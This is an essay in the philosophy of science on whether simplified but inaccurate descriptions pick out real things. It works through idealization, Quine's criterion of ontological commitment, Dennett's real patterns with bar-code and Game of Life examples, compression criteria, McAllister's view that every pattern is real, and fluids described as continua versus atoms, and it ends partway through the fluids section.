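# Whether useful but inaccurate abstractions are real: simplified models from gliders to minds

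## What it means for a useful description to be inaccurate

Philosophers disagree about whether the things that simplified descriptions refer to are real. For example, engineers treat water as a continuous fluid, though it consists of molecules. Schoolchildren learn that a rainbow has seven colours, though its light varies continuously. People explain that a neighbour crossed the road because she wanted coffee, without mentioning her nerve cells. Each of these descriptions is an abstraction, meaning that it leaves out detail. (The word can also refer to the thing described, such as the fluid, the colour or the desire.) Many abstractions are also partly false but still useful, often more useful than a more accurate description would be.

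The map of the London Underground has straight lines where the tracks bend, and shows stations evenly spaced whether they are a short walk or several miles apart. A passenger who relies on it still gets to the right platform. Nobody concludes from this that the tracks are straight or doubts that the stations exist. It is harder to say whether the lines exist. The Circle line shares nearly all its track with other lines, so a surveyor who walked the tunnels would find rails, platforms and signals, but no further object to label "Circle line". The line may be one of the things London contains, or only a convenient way of drawing the place. The same question arises about fluids, colours, beliefs and selves, where the answer matters much more.

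### Four kinds of inaccuracy

The mildest kind of inaccuracy is leaving out detail. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant), but doesn't include the position of any molecule. Countless arrangements of molecules count as one temperature, and physicists call this grouping of finer states coarse-graining. Every representation omits something, and as the American philosopher Catherine Elgin writes in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), "the truth is never the whole truth". Omission alone doesn't make a description false, so it gives no reason to doubt what the description does mention. It only leaves open whether temperature is something in its own right or shorthand for the molecules.

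Other descriptions draw a sharp line where there is none. Suppose a country's hillwalkers agree that a hill becomes a mountain at 3,000 feet. They then call a 2,999-foot summit a hill and a 3,001-foot summit a mountain, though nothing in the rock changes at that height. Both summits are real, but it is doubtful whether the boundary is, or whatever depends on it, such as the number of mountains in the country.

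Approximate values usually raise less doubt about whether something is real, because a quantity can exist even if the figure given for it is wrong. One exception is the speed of sound in dry air, which depends on temperature, pressure and the mix of gases. Elgin reports the philosopher Paul Teller's argument that these vary from place to place within any real sample, so there is no single exact speed for a textbook to get slightly wrong. She also points out that many different kinds of inaccuracy are called approximation. Some models are slightly wrong everywhere. Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another, is accurate only for materials that behave the same in every direction, and most do not. The economist's rational buyer resembles no actual buyer, but departures from rationality cancel out across a whole market.

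Finally, a description can be inaccurate because it posits something that does not exist. James Clerk Maxwell modelled the electromagnetic field as a mass of rotating vortices with tiny "idle wheels" between them. The wheels let physicists apply what they knew about mechanical forces to the field, but Maxwell never supposed that it contained wheels. *Pragmatism, Fictionalism, and Scientific Model Building* uses the term "fiction" only for the parts of a model that, in this way, refer to nothing that exists.

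In practice the last two kinds are hard to separate. The Hardy–Weinberg model, biologists' standard baseline for the spread of gene variants, treats a population as infinite. One can describe this as a very inaccurate value for the size of a real population, or as a correct description of a population that does not exist. Either way, the model is an idealization, a description that, for simplicity, includes something known to be false.

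### Two tables and two images

MacTutor's *Arthur Eddington's 1927 Gifford Lectures* reprints the British astrophysicist's famous statement of the conflict between everyday and scientific description. Eddington told his Edinburgh audience that he was sitting down to two tables. One was the familiar table, which was coloured, lasting and above all substantial. The other was the table of physics, mostly empty space in which electric charges rush about, with a combined bulk less than a million-millionth of the table's. The second table supports a sheet of paper as well as the first does, because the charges keep striking the sheet from below. Eddington said that, according to physics, only the second table was "really there". But he also granted that the two were "ultimately to be identified after some fashion", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If there is one table under two descriptions,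 and the table of physics is there, then so is the familiar one. People are wrong about some of its properties, for instance when they believe that it fills its space without gaps.

Wilfrid Sellars gave the contrast its usual names in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*. The manifest image is the world as common sense describes it, and the scientific image is the world as science describes it. Both involve careful thought. The manifest image can include statistics and findings such as that litmus paper turns red in acid, but by definition it excludes explaining perceptible things by postulating imperceptible ones.

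Sellars considered three ways manifest objects might relate to systems of particles. They might be identical with those systems, as a forest is identical with a number of trees. They might be what really exists, with the particles as a symbolic way of representing them. Or they might be appearances, to human minds, of a reality that consists of particles. The first answer works well for a ladder, since pieces of wood make a ladder by having certain shapes and standing in certain relations, though no piece is itself a ladder. Sellars thought it works badly for a pink ice cube, which looks pink down to its smallest region although none of its particles has any colour. The first answer may therefore fit some of an object's properties but not others.

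### Realism and its rivals

Suppose someone has just heard Eddington describe tables as mostly empty space, and says "There is a table in this room", meaning the familiar, solid table. According to realism about tables, the table exists and is made of particles, and the sentence can be true. Instrumentalism treats the sentence as a tool for predicting where a sheet of paper will rest and where someone will bump their shin, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the existence of tables. For a fictionalist, the sentence is a useful pretence, false if taken literally, because nothing in the room is solid in the required way. Eliminativism denies that tables exist, however useful the word is.

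The two middle views, instrumentalism and fictionalism, are closely related. Fine (1998), in *Fictionalism*, describes instrumentalism as the view that what matters about a theory is its reliability in practice, and fictionalism as adding that science often employs useful fictions. Fictionalists and eliminativists can agree entirely about what is in a room but disagree about whether talk of tables is worth defending.

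A person can take different positions about different things. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that a theory's success justifies believing only what it implies about observable things. *Mirrors without warnings* (Frigg and Nguyen, 2019) calls this view the most prominent form of anti-realism about science. Someone who accepts it will believe in Eddington's familiar table but suspend judgement about the electric charges.

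### Quine's rule

W. V. Quine's *On What There Is* (1948) gives the standard test for which things a description commits its users to believing exist. They are exactly the things that words like "something", "everything" and "there is" must range over for the description to be true. The test relies on these words, called quantifiers, rather than on names, because one can meaningfully use the name "Pegasus" to deny that there is such a horse. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but no extra entity called whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires species, unless somebody finds a paraphrase that doesn't refer to them.

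The rule identifies a theory's ontology, the things that exist according to the theory. Quine insisted that whether they actually exist is "another question", which he answered the way one chooses a theory in physics, by adopting the simplest scheme that fits experience. Together, these steps give the familiar doctrine that one should believe in whatever the best available theories quantify over. PhilPapers' *Quantification and Ontology* lists several groups of dissenters, including philosophers who separate being from existence and others who think that predicates also carry ontological commitments.

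Idealized theories cause trouble even for those who accept the rule. In the Hardy–Weinberg model, a gene has two variants, A and a, with shares p and q. If mating is random and nothing else disturbs the shares, the next generation contains AA, Aa and aa individuals in the proportions p², 2pq and q². If p is 0.7, these are 49, 42 and 9 per cent. But the result is exact only for an infinite population, because in a finite one chance shifts the shares from one generation to the next (genetic drift). Taken literally, then, a central model of population genetics quantifies over an infinite population, although no real population is infinite.

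A follower of Quine could replace "infinite" with "large enough for drift to be negligible". That is sensible, but Quine's rule doesn't specify which phrases need rewriting, so somebody has to know that already. A second option is to wait for a theory free of idealizations, which looks unpromising. Physicists still use pV = nRT, even though the virial equation describes real gases as precisely as anyone likes if one keeps adding terms. A third option is to stress that the rule concerns what must exist for a theory to be true, so using a theory known to be false doesn't commit anyone to the existence of anything. This removes the commitment to infinite populations, but it also removes the commitment to genes. It seems that Quine's rule only works once someone has separated the serious parts of a theory from the conveniences, and usefulness can't be the test for that because the infinite population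 is useful too.

### Falsehoods that help

In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued that scientists and mathematicians constantly reason from assumptions they know to be false. He distinguished these fictions from hypotheses. A hypothesis is a guess that experience may confirm, whereas people who use a fiction know from the start that it is false and keep it because it helps. He also divided fictions into semi-fictions, which only conflict with reality, and real fictions, which also contradict themselves. Delaney treats this division as central in *Hans Vaihinger's Hume*.

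Elgin uses the example of a dripping tap to show how false assumptions can aid understanding. Close to the moment when a drop breaks off, physicists treat the thinning neck of water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they reduce equations that nobody knows how to solve in full to a one-dimensional problem. The solution explains why different liquids, dripping in different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point. A complete calculation for each drop, if anyone could do it, would obscure this common shape with details specific to each liquid and tap. Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods and denies that they merely make up for the limits of human minds. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she writes that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns of fluid dynamics.

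Angela Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, gives a larger role to the people who want the explanation. Game theory explains why cooperation is advantageous among both bacteria and governments, using the false assumption that strategies spread in proportion to their success. If the true genetics replaced that assumption, the explanation would fit the bacteria better but no longer cover the governments. On her account, the assumption helps because it is false, since an accurate one would have destroyed the general pattern. Daniel Dennett tied patterns to how far a description of the data can be compressed, as Gładziejewski (2025) recounts in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*. Potochnik's best evidence is that scientists keep their idealizations even when more accurate substitutes are available, which would be hard to defend if explanation aimed only at truth.

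The main objection is that these falsehoods are false only when taken literally. Frigg and Nguyen set out three claims that cannot all hold: that truth is necessary for accepting something in science, that scientific claims must be taken literally, and that much accepted science is literally false. Elgin gives up the first claim, while Frigg and Nguyen would give up the second. On a world map, Chicago and London may lie 40 centimetres apart. Nobody calls this an error, because readers use the map's scale, one millimetre to ten miles, to work out a distance of about 4,000 miles. Models also have keys for interpreting them, mostly unwritten ones that students learn through practice. Under the right key, "infinite population" means only that there are enough real animals for drift to be negligible, which may well be true.

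Potochnik replies that the explanation was supposed to be about a real gas or a real population, and that no real gas consists of particles without size or mutual attraction. She adds that moving quickly to the translated truth hides what the falsehood contributed. Her case seems strong as an account of why scientists idealize, but it matters less for deciding what exists, because the two sides hardly differ on that. Neither believes in infinite populations. Potochnik says that nothing in her view requires giving up scientific realism, and Frigg and Nguyen say that both realists and anti-realists can use their keys.

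One weakness of keys is that someone can write one after the fact for almost any description that works. Chemists once held that heat was a fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies into cold ones. If equal amounts of water at 80 and 20 degrees are mixed and no caloric escapes, the theory correctly predicts a temperature of 50 degrees. A key that translates "caloric" as "energy" makes the calculation true, but it doesn't make caloric real. The calculation works because energy passes from the hot water to the cold without loss. This also explains where the theory fails. Drilling a cannon produces heat for as long as the drilling continues, whereas a store of fluid would run out.

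Before deciding whether the objects in a useful description are real, we should ask what in it is false and in which of the four ways, what it is useful for and to whom, and what in the world explains its success. On the metro map, the straight tracks and even gaps are false. They help passengers decide where to change trains, but they mislead anyone who decides to walk. The map works because the order of the stations and the places where lines meet are the same on paper as underground. Drawing the Circle line helps because trains regularly run through that sequence of stations, and would do so even if nobody had ever drawn a map. That is a fair reason to call the line real, as a regular service rather than a length of track.

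## Centres of gravity and patterns in a grid of cells

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known general argument for counting regularities like the Circle line as real. He wanted to defend the reality of beliefs, but he first applied the argument to centres of gravity, patterns of printed dots and the Game of Life.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

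An object's centre of gravity is the average position of its weight. If a light rod has a one-kilogram ball at one end and a three-kilogram ball at the other, 40 centimetres away, the centre of gravity is 10 centimetres from the heavier ball, and the rod balances there. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no metal. Engineers rely on centres of gravity to predict, for example, whether a bus parked across a slope will topple, without considering the seats and the engine separately. The bus topples when the vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its wheels.

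Dennett had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith considered centres of gravity useful fictions. He wrote that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not involve two point masses, even if the assumption that it does is good enough for many calculations. Fred Dretske called himself a realist about centres of gravity. He agreed that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but argued that the pulls add up to a single resultant force that acts through a point.

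Smith and Dretske disagree over whether a point with nothing in particular located at it can count as real. They hardly disagree about the physics. Smith denies that the Moon's mass sits at one point, but Dretske never claimed that it does. Dennett split the dispute into two questions. The first is whether abstract objects such as mathematical points exist at all, and the answer is the same for every point. His example was his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but worthless. The second question is what makes centres of gravity better than lost sock centres. Dennett answered that they are "(somehow) good abstract objects", which help people to represent real forces. The "somehow" leaves much unexplained, and he used the notion of a pattern to explain it.

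### A bar code with mistakes in it

Dennett printed six rectangles, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black, to make five upright black bars. He called this pattern bar code. He also had the program print some dots, chosen at random, in the wrong colour. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, and in another so many dots are wrong that nobody can see any bars.

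To decide whether bar code is really there in a frame, Dennett considered how many bits it would take to send the frame to somebody else. The sender can always list every dot, which takes 900 bits. This verbatim record, the bit map, works for any frame, however disorderly. If the frame is nearly a bar code, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a verbatim record can reproduce it.

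How much the bars save depends on the noise. A plain list of exceptions soon gets expensive, because it takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. At a noise rate of 1% there are about nine exceptions, which cost 90 bits. At 25% there are about 225, and listing them costs 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. But there is a cheaper way. Sender and receiver can agree in advance on a numbered catalogue of all the ways in which 225 dots out of 900 can be wrong, and the sender then transmits only a catalogue number. At a noise rate of p this costs about 900 × H(p) bits, where

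H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy, the average amount of information in an event that happens with probability p. The exceptions then cost about 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%. At 25%, therefore, the bars still save about 170 bits, less whatever it takes to describe them. At 50% they save nothing, because half the dots disagree with the bars, as they would if someone had tossed a coin for each.

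Dennett argued that the sender cannot shorten the message by naming a frame "A" and transmitting only that letter, because the code has to work for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so the names would have to be as long as the bit maps.

Noticing a pattern depends on the observer's eyesight and interests, but the existence of a shorter description does not. People see the bars easily because human vision is good at detecting edges. If somebody wrote out a moderately noisy frame as a row of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the digits wouldn't line up with the groups of ten dots, and the row would look random. Dennett's noise is a more extreme case because it came from a computer's random-number generator, which is a short program. Anyone with the program and its starting value could reproduce every "random" dot. Strictly speaking, then, even the frame with no visible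 bars contains a real pattern, though it isn't bar code and no one would find it by looking.

People can also describe the same frame more or less precisely, as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on, as bar code with 25% noise, or simply as bar code. The last description is useful but, taken literally, false of about 225 dots. Adding the error rate, as the second description does, makes it accurate without making it much longer.

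### Gliders

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either on or off, that advances in steps called ticks. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies them patiently can predict its future without error.

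Some arrangements never change, and some flash back and forth. The simplest one that travels is the glider, which has five cells on at every tick:

```
Tick 0     Tick 1     Tick 2     Tick 3     Tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
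```

At tick 0, the cell at the top and the one at the bottom left each have only one neighbour on, so both turn off. Two empty cells have exactly three neighbours on, so both turn on. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. After eight ticks the glider occupies none of its original cells.

To work out where the glider will be after 400 ticks, someone who thinks in gliders divides 400 by four and gets 100 cells to the right and 100 down. Someone who thinks in cells has to check the eight neighbours of each of the 25 cells that could change, and do this 400 times, which makes 80,000 checks. In *The Existence of Software*, Steinhart writes the glider's behaviour as a loop of four rules, each of which gives the next shape and any shift in position without reference to neighbouring cells. He proposes that an object exists on the grid wherever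 a rule independent of the cell rule generates what happens there. The r-pentomino also starts as five cells, but it fails this test because, according to Steinhart, only the cell rule can reproduce the sprawl it grows into.

The glider rule is a shortcut that sometimes gives wrong predictions. If a glider hits a blinker, a bar of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, both are destroyed. If it hits a shape called an eater, the glider disappears within four ticks and the eater returns to its original form. Predictions about gliders therefore need a condition such as "provided nothing gets in the way", which predictions about cells never need.

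On a grid of about a million cells, it takes some 24 bits to give a glider's position, heading and stage, and about 100 bits to list its five cells one by one. Describing the cells as a glider therefore compresses a snapshot of the grid. It hardly compresses the grid's later history, because the starting arrangement and the cell rule already determine all of it, and the rule takes only a few bits to state, but it does save computation in predicting that history. Dennett's test counts bits, so it doesn't distinguish a short description that is quick to use from one that takes 80,000 checks, although his argument depends heavily on the difference.

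Describing the pattern instead of its cells saves more work as the pattern gets larger. Programmers have shown that gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. Dennett quotes a calculation that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide. If such a machine were playing chess, an observer who knew this could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to apply the cell rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks.

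### Two bettors

Different people can find different patterns in the same data and make money betting on them. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts the dots from a plain bar-code pattern and allows for a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated pattern gives wrong predictions only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern can't be an illusion, because he makes money by betting on it.

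Suppose Jones is wrong about one dot in four and both men bet £1 a time at even odds. Jones makes 50p a bet on average and Brown makes 90p. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two bets for every one of Brown's, and he earns £1 in the time Brown earns 90p.

The two patterns don't contradict each other. "Bar code with 25% noise" is true of the series even if some of the noise follows a rule. Jones would be mistaken only if he added that nobody could predict his errors. Time, skill and the consequences of mistakes determine which pattern is more useful, but not how often either pattern matches the dots.

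Dennett thought that evolution and culture had made most such choices for us, and so produced what Sellars called the manifest image. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that hunts insects has to track them one at a time, but an anteater works over an area full of ants and can treat them as a mass, like water. Scientists make similar trade-offs when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday engineering, or treat an inherited trait as the effect of a single gene. Wallace's *Everett and Structure* later restated Dennett's idea as a criterion for physics, under which a pattern's reality depends on the explanatory power and predictive reliability of theories that include it.

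### Choosing between descriptions

Any improvement on the bit map passes Dennett's test, so a great many patterns pass. A researcher who has to choose one can use the principle of minimum description length. For data D and a model M, this says to choose the model with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. A very simple model is cheap to state but needs many corrections, and an elaborate one has the opposite fault.

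Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. He compares three models by their length in bits, adding one bit for each error and leaving out the instruction to repeat. "01101111" twice has the lowest total, at 10 bits, compared with 12 for "01" eight times and 16 for the string written out in full. However, "01101110" twice, which isn't one of his three models, reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits.

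His way of counting errors also gives an odd result. The model "1" sixteen times takes one bit to state and makes six errors, for a total of 7, which is lower than even the exact description's total. But a receiver who knows there are six errors still doesn't know where they are. There are 8,008 ways to place six errors among sixteen positions, so specifying where they are takes about 13 bits.

| Model | Bits to state it | Errors | Total at one bit per error | Total with error positions |
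|---|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | about 15 |
| "01101111" twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | about 15 |
| The whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| "01101110" twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| "1" sixteen times | 1 | 6 | 7 | about 14 |

With the positions included, the exact repetition gives a much shorter description. It was in the string whichever models anyone compared, which is what Dennett meant by "whether or not anyone can concoct it". No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. A researcher can therefore prove that data contain a pattern by producing a short description, but failing to find one does very little to show that there is no pattern.

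A theory of real patterns has to allow for patterns that describe only part of a dataset, because even the best description of the whole may not be what scientists want. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the example of CpG islands, stretches of DNA with an unusually high concentration of one pair of letters. Biologists study these islands as an important pattern, although nobody could reconstruct a genome from their locations alone.

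### Ladyman and Ross's stricter definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea to the whole of science in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They wanted fewer patterns to count as real, and they didn't want whether a pattern is real to depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Their definition of a real pattern has three requirements.

A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it lets someone calculate what they haven't yet observed from what they already know. This excludes regularities that happen to fit only the data in hand. Ladyman and Ross require the calculation to work for many unobserved inputs, because otherwise a machine with the single instruction "given this input, print that output" would qualify.

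The pattern must also carry information about some data in a form with less logical depth than the bit map. Logical depth is the number of steps needed to produce a string from its shortest program. The requirement is meant to exclude patterns that only transcribe the data. Because it counts steps, it also reflects the computation saved by describing the grid in terms of gliders. Suñé and Martínez instead use the length of the shortest program, which is the more common measure but does not reflect this saving.

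Finally, the pattern must not be redundant. If a physically possible device could work out the same data from another real pattern of lower depth, the deeper pattern does not count as real. The restriction to physically possible devices rules out patterns that only an observer outside the universe could use.

Suñé and Martínez found that redundant patterns still qualify as real. They imagine a random 600-megabyte string, divided into three 200-megabyte parts, and a dataset consisting of two copies of it. The first part is a real pattern in the dataset because it occurs twice. If 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are added to that part, a researcher learns nothing more from the longer string, yet it also qualifies as real. Only a simpler pattern that reproduces the entire dataset could disqualify it, and no pattern shorter than 600 megabytes can do that.

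To fix this, they call a pattern dispensable if some simpler pattern already contains all its information about the data. The padded string is then dispensable, because its first part alone contains the same information. Neither Jones's nor Brown's pattern is dispensable, since Jones's is simpler and Brown's contains extra information. The lost sock centre probably is dispensable. It might roughly indicate where Dennett would lose his next sock, but his home address would be a better guide.

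Suñé and Martínez admit that one problem remains for every definition of this type. Any random string becomes a real pattern in a dataset created to contain it twice, so anything can count as real if anyone may make up the data.

### Whether every pattern is real

James McAllister thinks no definition can solve this problem. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), he argues that nothing distinguishes real patterns from unreal ones, so we should accept them all. His argument starts from arithmetic. We can subtract any pattern from a series of measurements of the same length and call the remainder noise. The measurements are then the sum of that pattern and the noise.

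Scientists find several patterns in the same data. Measurements of the sea's surface show that it is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth spins. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. At the Panama Canal, the sea is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end than at the Atlantic end, which oceanographers attribute to causes such as currents and differences in water density. Someone studying the Earth's spin would treat the local differences as noise.

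McAllister allows that some patterns might be unreal if there were an objective way to tell which, but he rejects both of Dennett's criteria. If a pattern fits one set of data with 25% noise and the next with 40%, people would say that it had failed to project. McAllister says that it is present in both sets, and that denying its reality would base a claim about the world on an arbitrary threshold. He adds that if we had all the observations that science will ever make, the order in which we examined them couldn't matter.

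The bettors suggest a reply to McAllister. Suppose someone looks at 900 tosses of a fair coin and then writes down a string that matches 675 of them. They use the string to bet on the next 900 tosses, staking £2 to win £1 on each. They expect it to be wrong 25% of the time, which would give them a profit of £225. But it matches only about half of the new tosses, and they lose about £450. They can follow McAllister and revise their estimate of the noise to 50%, but then the string doesn't help them bet at any odds.

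The bettor chose the noise budget of 25%, and McAllister is right that nothing in reality depends on it. But the level at which the string becomes useless isn't a matter of taste. It depends on how well someone could predict the data without the pattern. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield say that a method has captured a pattern if it predicts better than treating the data as independent events. For a fair coin, this puts the limit at 50% errors, which is also where bar code stops saving bits. If nine dots in ten are black, however, someone who always guesses "black" is wrong only 10% of the time, so a pattern has to improve on that.

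Close to the limit, a real pattern can fail the compression test if the sample is small. A pattern with 49% noise saves only about a quarter of a bit over 900 dots, much less than the length of its description. Over 140,000 dots it saves about 40 bits, which might be enough to offset that length.

McAllister is right about the order of observations, but his point doesn't count against projection. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) review the debate over why successful predictions impress people more than explanations after the fact. On the accounts they follow, what matters is whether someone built the theory to fit the evidence, not when the evidence was found. One could therefore split McAllister's complete set of observations in half, fit a pattern to one half and check it against the other. Bar code will pass this check, but a string copied from coin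 tosses will fail it however one divides the observations.

McAllister argues against compression by describing an experiment in which a real cause produces a pattern that at first compresses the data best. The experimenter then changes the other causes so that the noise resembles a bogus pattern, which now compresses the data better. This shows that a single dataset can mislead, and that the best compression is a poor guide to what is real. But if the experimenter can produce the bogus pattern reliably, it has become a projectible fact about the apparatus and is no longer bogus. If it appeared once by luck, the next run will show that it was bogus.

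McAllister also argues that the world must cause each component of a measurement, because it causes the whole measurement and the total would otherwise be undetermined. This doesn't follow. Suppose Ann pays £12 of a £20 restaurant bill and Ben pays £8. An accountant can write the total as £15 plus £5, but nobody paid either amount. The payments determine the total, but not every way of dividing it corresponds to what someone paid. McAllister leaves open whether one structure in the world might give rise to many patterns, though he suspects that there are as many structures as patterns. If one structure can give rise to many patterns, "all patterns are real" may mean little more than that all data have causes.

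He is more persuasive about noise. Astronomers who studied starlight used to ignore the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their records. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines in old records to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. As with Jones and Brown, one researcher can use as evidence what another discards as noise. But the ozone lines were worth recovering because, unlike the string fitted to coin tosses, they vary with something outside the records.

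McAllister has held versions of his view since at least 1997, when *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* argued that which patterns count as phenomena depends on the investigator. *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010) already treated all patterns as physically significant. Replying on behalf of scientific realism, Brading (2010) advised realists not to reject a plurality of ontologies from the start, and to look for forms of realism that allow some kinds of plurality. Her reply concedes part of McAllister's case without accepting every arbitrary string. Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter of the book that contains McAllister's latest version, but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

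*Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman's contribution to the same book, suggests another reply. He still holds that nothing is real without projectibility, but he adds that there is more than one kind of evidence for a real object. Atoms were generally accepted only after chemists and physicists had found many different kinds of evidence for them. He thinks the Game of Life is misleading in this respect, because the only evidence of a glider is the state of the cells, whereas temperature has many kinds of effects. McAllister says that he has elsewhere criticised appeals to agreement between datasets. Still, requiring several kinds of evidence does separate Dennett's two points, the centre of gravity and the lost sock centre. The only way to find the lost sock centre is to find the socks, but anyone can find the centre of gravity of a piece of card by hanging it from two corners in turn and drawing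 a vertical line down from each, and the card will then balance on a pencil where the lines cross.

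## Fluids and the atoms that make them up

People can detect a fluid in many more ways than they can detect a glider. Water pushes on the walls of a tank, carries sound and drags on a spoon. Physicists who predict these effects usually treat water as continuous, although it is made of separate molecules. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) uses fluids as a simple case of two successful theories that describe the same thing but contradict each other about what it contains.

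His example is a sealed box, a few centimetres across, full of water, chlorine gas or molten iron. The box's contents can be described as about 10²⁴ atoms that obey Newton's laws and exert short-range forces on their neighbours. A complete description takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. The contents can also be described as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. The fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws to a continuous substance with viscosity, or internal friction.

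The second description is false in treating the fluid as smooth. The equations assign a density to every point, but most points in a gas lie in the empty space between molecules. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, explain that a "point" in these equations stands for a small region containing many particles, and the density is an average over that region. This interpretation is a key in Frigg and Nguyen's sense, like the scale of a map. It works only if a region can be small enough to treat as a point but large enough to have a steady average.

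### How small a piece of fluid can be

A gas at room conditions has about 2.4 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre. As molecules move in and out of a region, the number inside typically varies by about the square root of its average.

| Width of cube | Average number of molecules | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | under 0.000001% |
| 1 micrometre | 24 million | 0.02% |
| 10 nanometres | 24 | 20% |
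| 1 nanometre | 0.024 | about 650% |

An engineer who designs a ventilation duct can therefore ignore the variation. In a cube one nanometre wide, the average density is useless, because the cube is empty about 98% of the time and a single molecule inside makes it forty times as dense as the surrounding gas. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives a similar square-root rule for temperature, which is sharply defined for a roomful of air but not for two dozen molecules.

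However, a fluid model needs more than steady averages. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. A cube of air that wide contains some 8,000 molecules, so its density is steady to about 1%. But in a channel that narrow, molecules hit the walls about as often as they hit each other, and the Navier–Stokes equations no longer predict the flow. The gas's density, velocity and temperature are no longer enough to work out what it will do next.

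### Why averages can predict

On larger scales the averages do predict what happens, because collisions leave some quantities unchanged. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, and its velocity soon has little to do with what it was before. But a collision only passes momentum and energy from one molecule to another, without changing the totals. The mass in a region can therefore change only if molecules cross its boundary. In symbols,

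∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0,

where ρ is the density and u the average velocity. The first term is the rate at which the density rises, and the second is the net rate at which mass flows out. Similar equations hold for energy and for momentum in each of the three directions.

Pulvirenti and Simonella point out that these five equations follow from mechanics alone but don't yet form a complete theory. The momentum equations include the pressure, which depends on how the molecules move and interact. To calculate it, physicists assume that each small region is in thermal equilibrium, so that its pressure depends only on its density and temperature.

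In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of fluids from the behavior of atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, gave one for a gas of colliding hard spheres. They first let the number of spheres grow and their diameter shrink while keeping the collision rate fixed. This leads to Boltzmann's equation, which describes how many particles are at each place with each velocity. They then let the collision rate grow without limit, which shrinks the distance between collisions to zero and yields the fluid equations. Oscar Lanford had proved the first step in 1975, but only for very short times.

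In this limit the fraction of the box filled by the spheres shrinks to zero, so the proof covers thin gases that obey the ideal gas law but not water or molten iron. Pulvirenti and Simonella call the proof a landmark, but say that the direct derivation for real, dense fluids remains open because nobody can yet show that Newtonian particles settle into equilibrium as the derivation requires. Wallace writes that physicists have completed "huge parts" of the reduction of fluids to atoms. That fairly describes their calculations, many of which match measured viscosities and heat capacities, but mathematicians have proved much less.

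The derivation also needs more than the laws of atoms. Those laws work equally well backwards in time, whereas stirred water comes to rest and never starts to swirl by itself. Wallace notes that physicists have to add an assumption that distinguishes past from future at some point in the derivation. Deng and Hani, for example, assume that their spheres start in a random arrangement, almost independent of one another.

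### Disunity and composition

By Quine's rule, people who accept the atomic theory should believe in atoms, and people who accept fluid dynamics should believe in fluids. But the atomic theory doesn't mention fluids, and Wallace pretends for now that it is the fundamental theory of the box. He considers three ways of reconciling the two theories and rejects them all.

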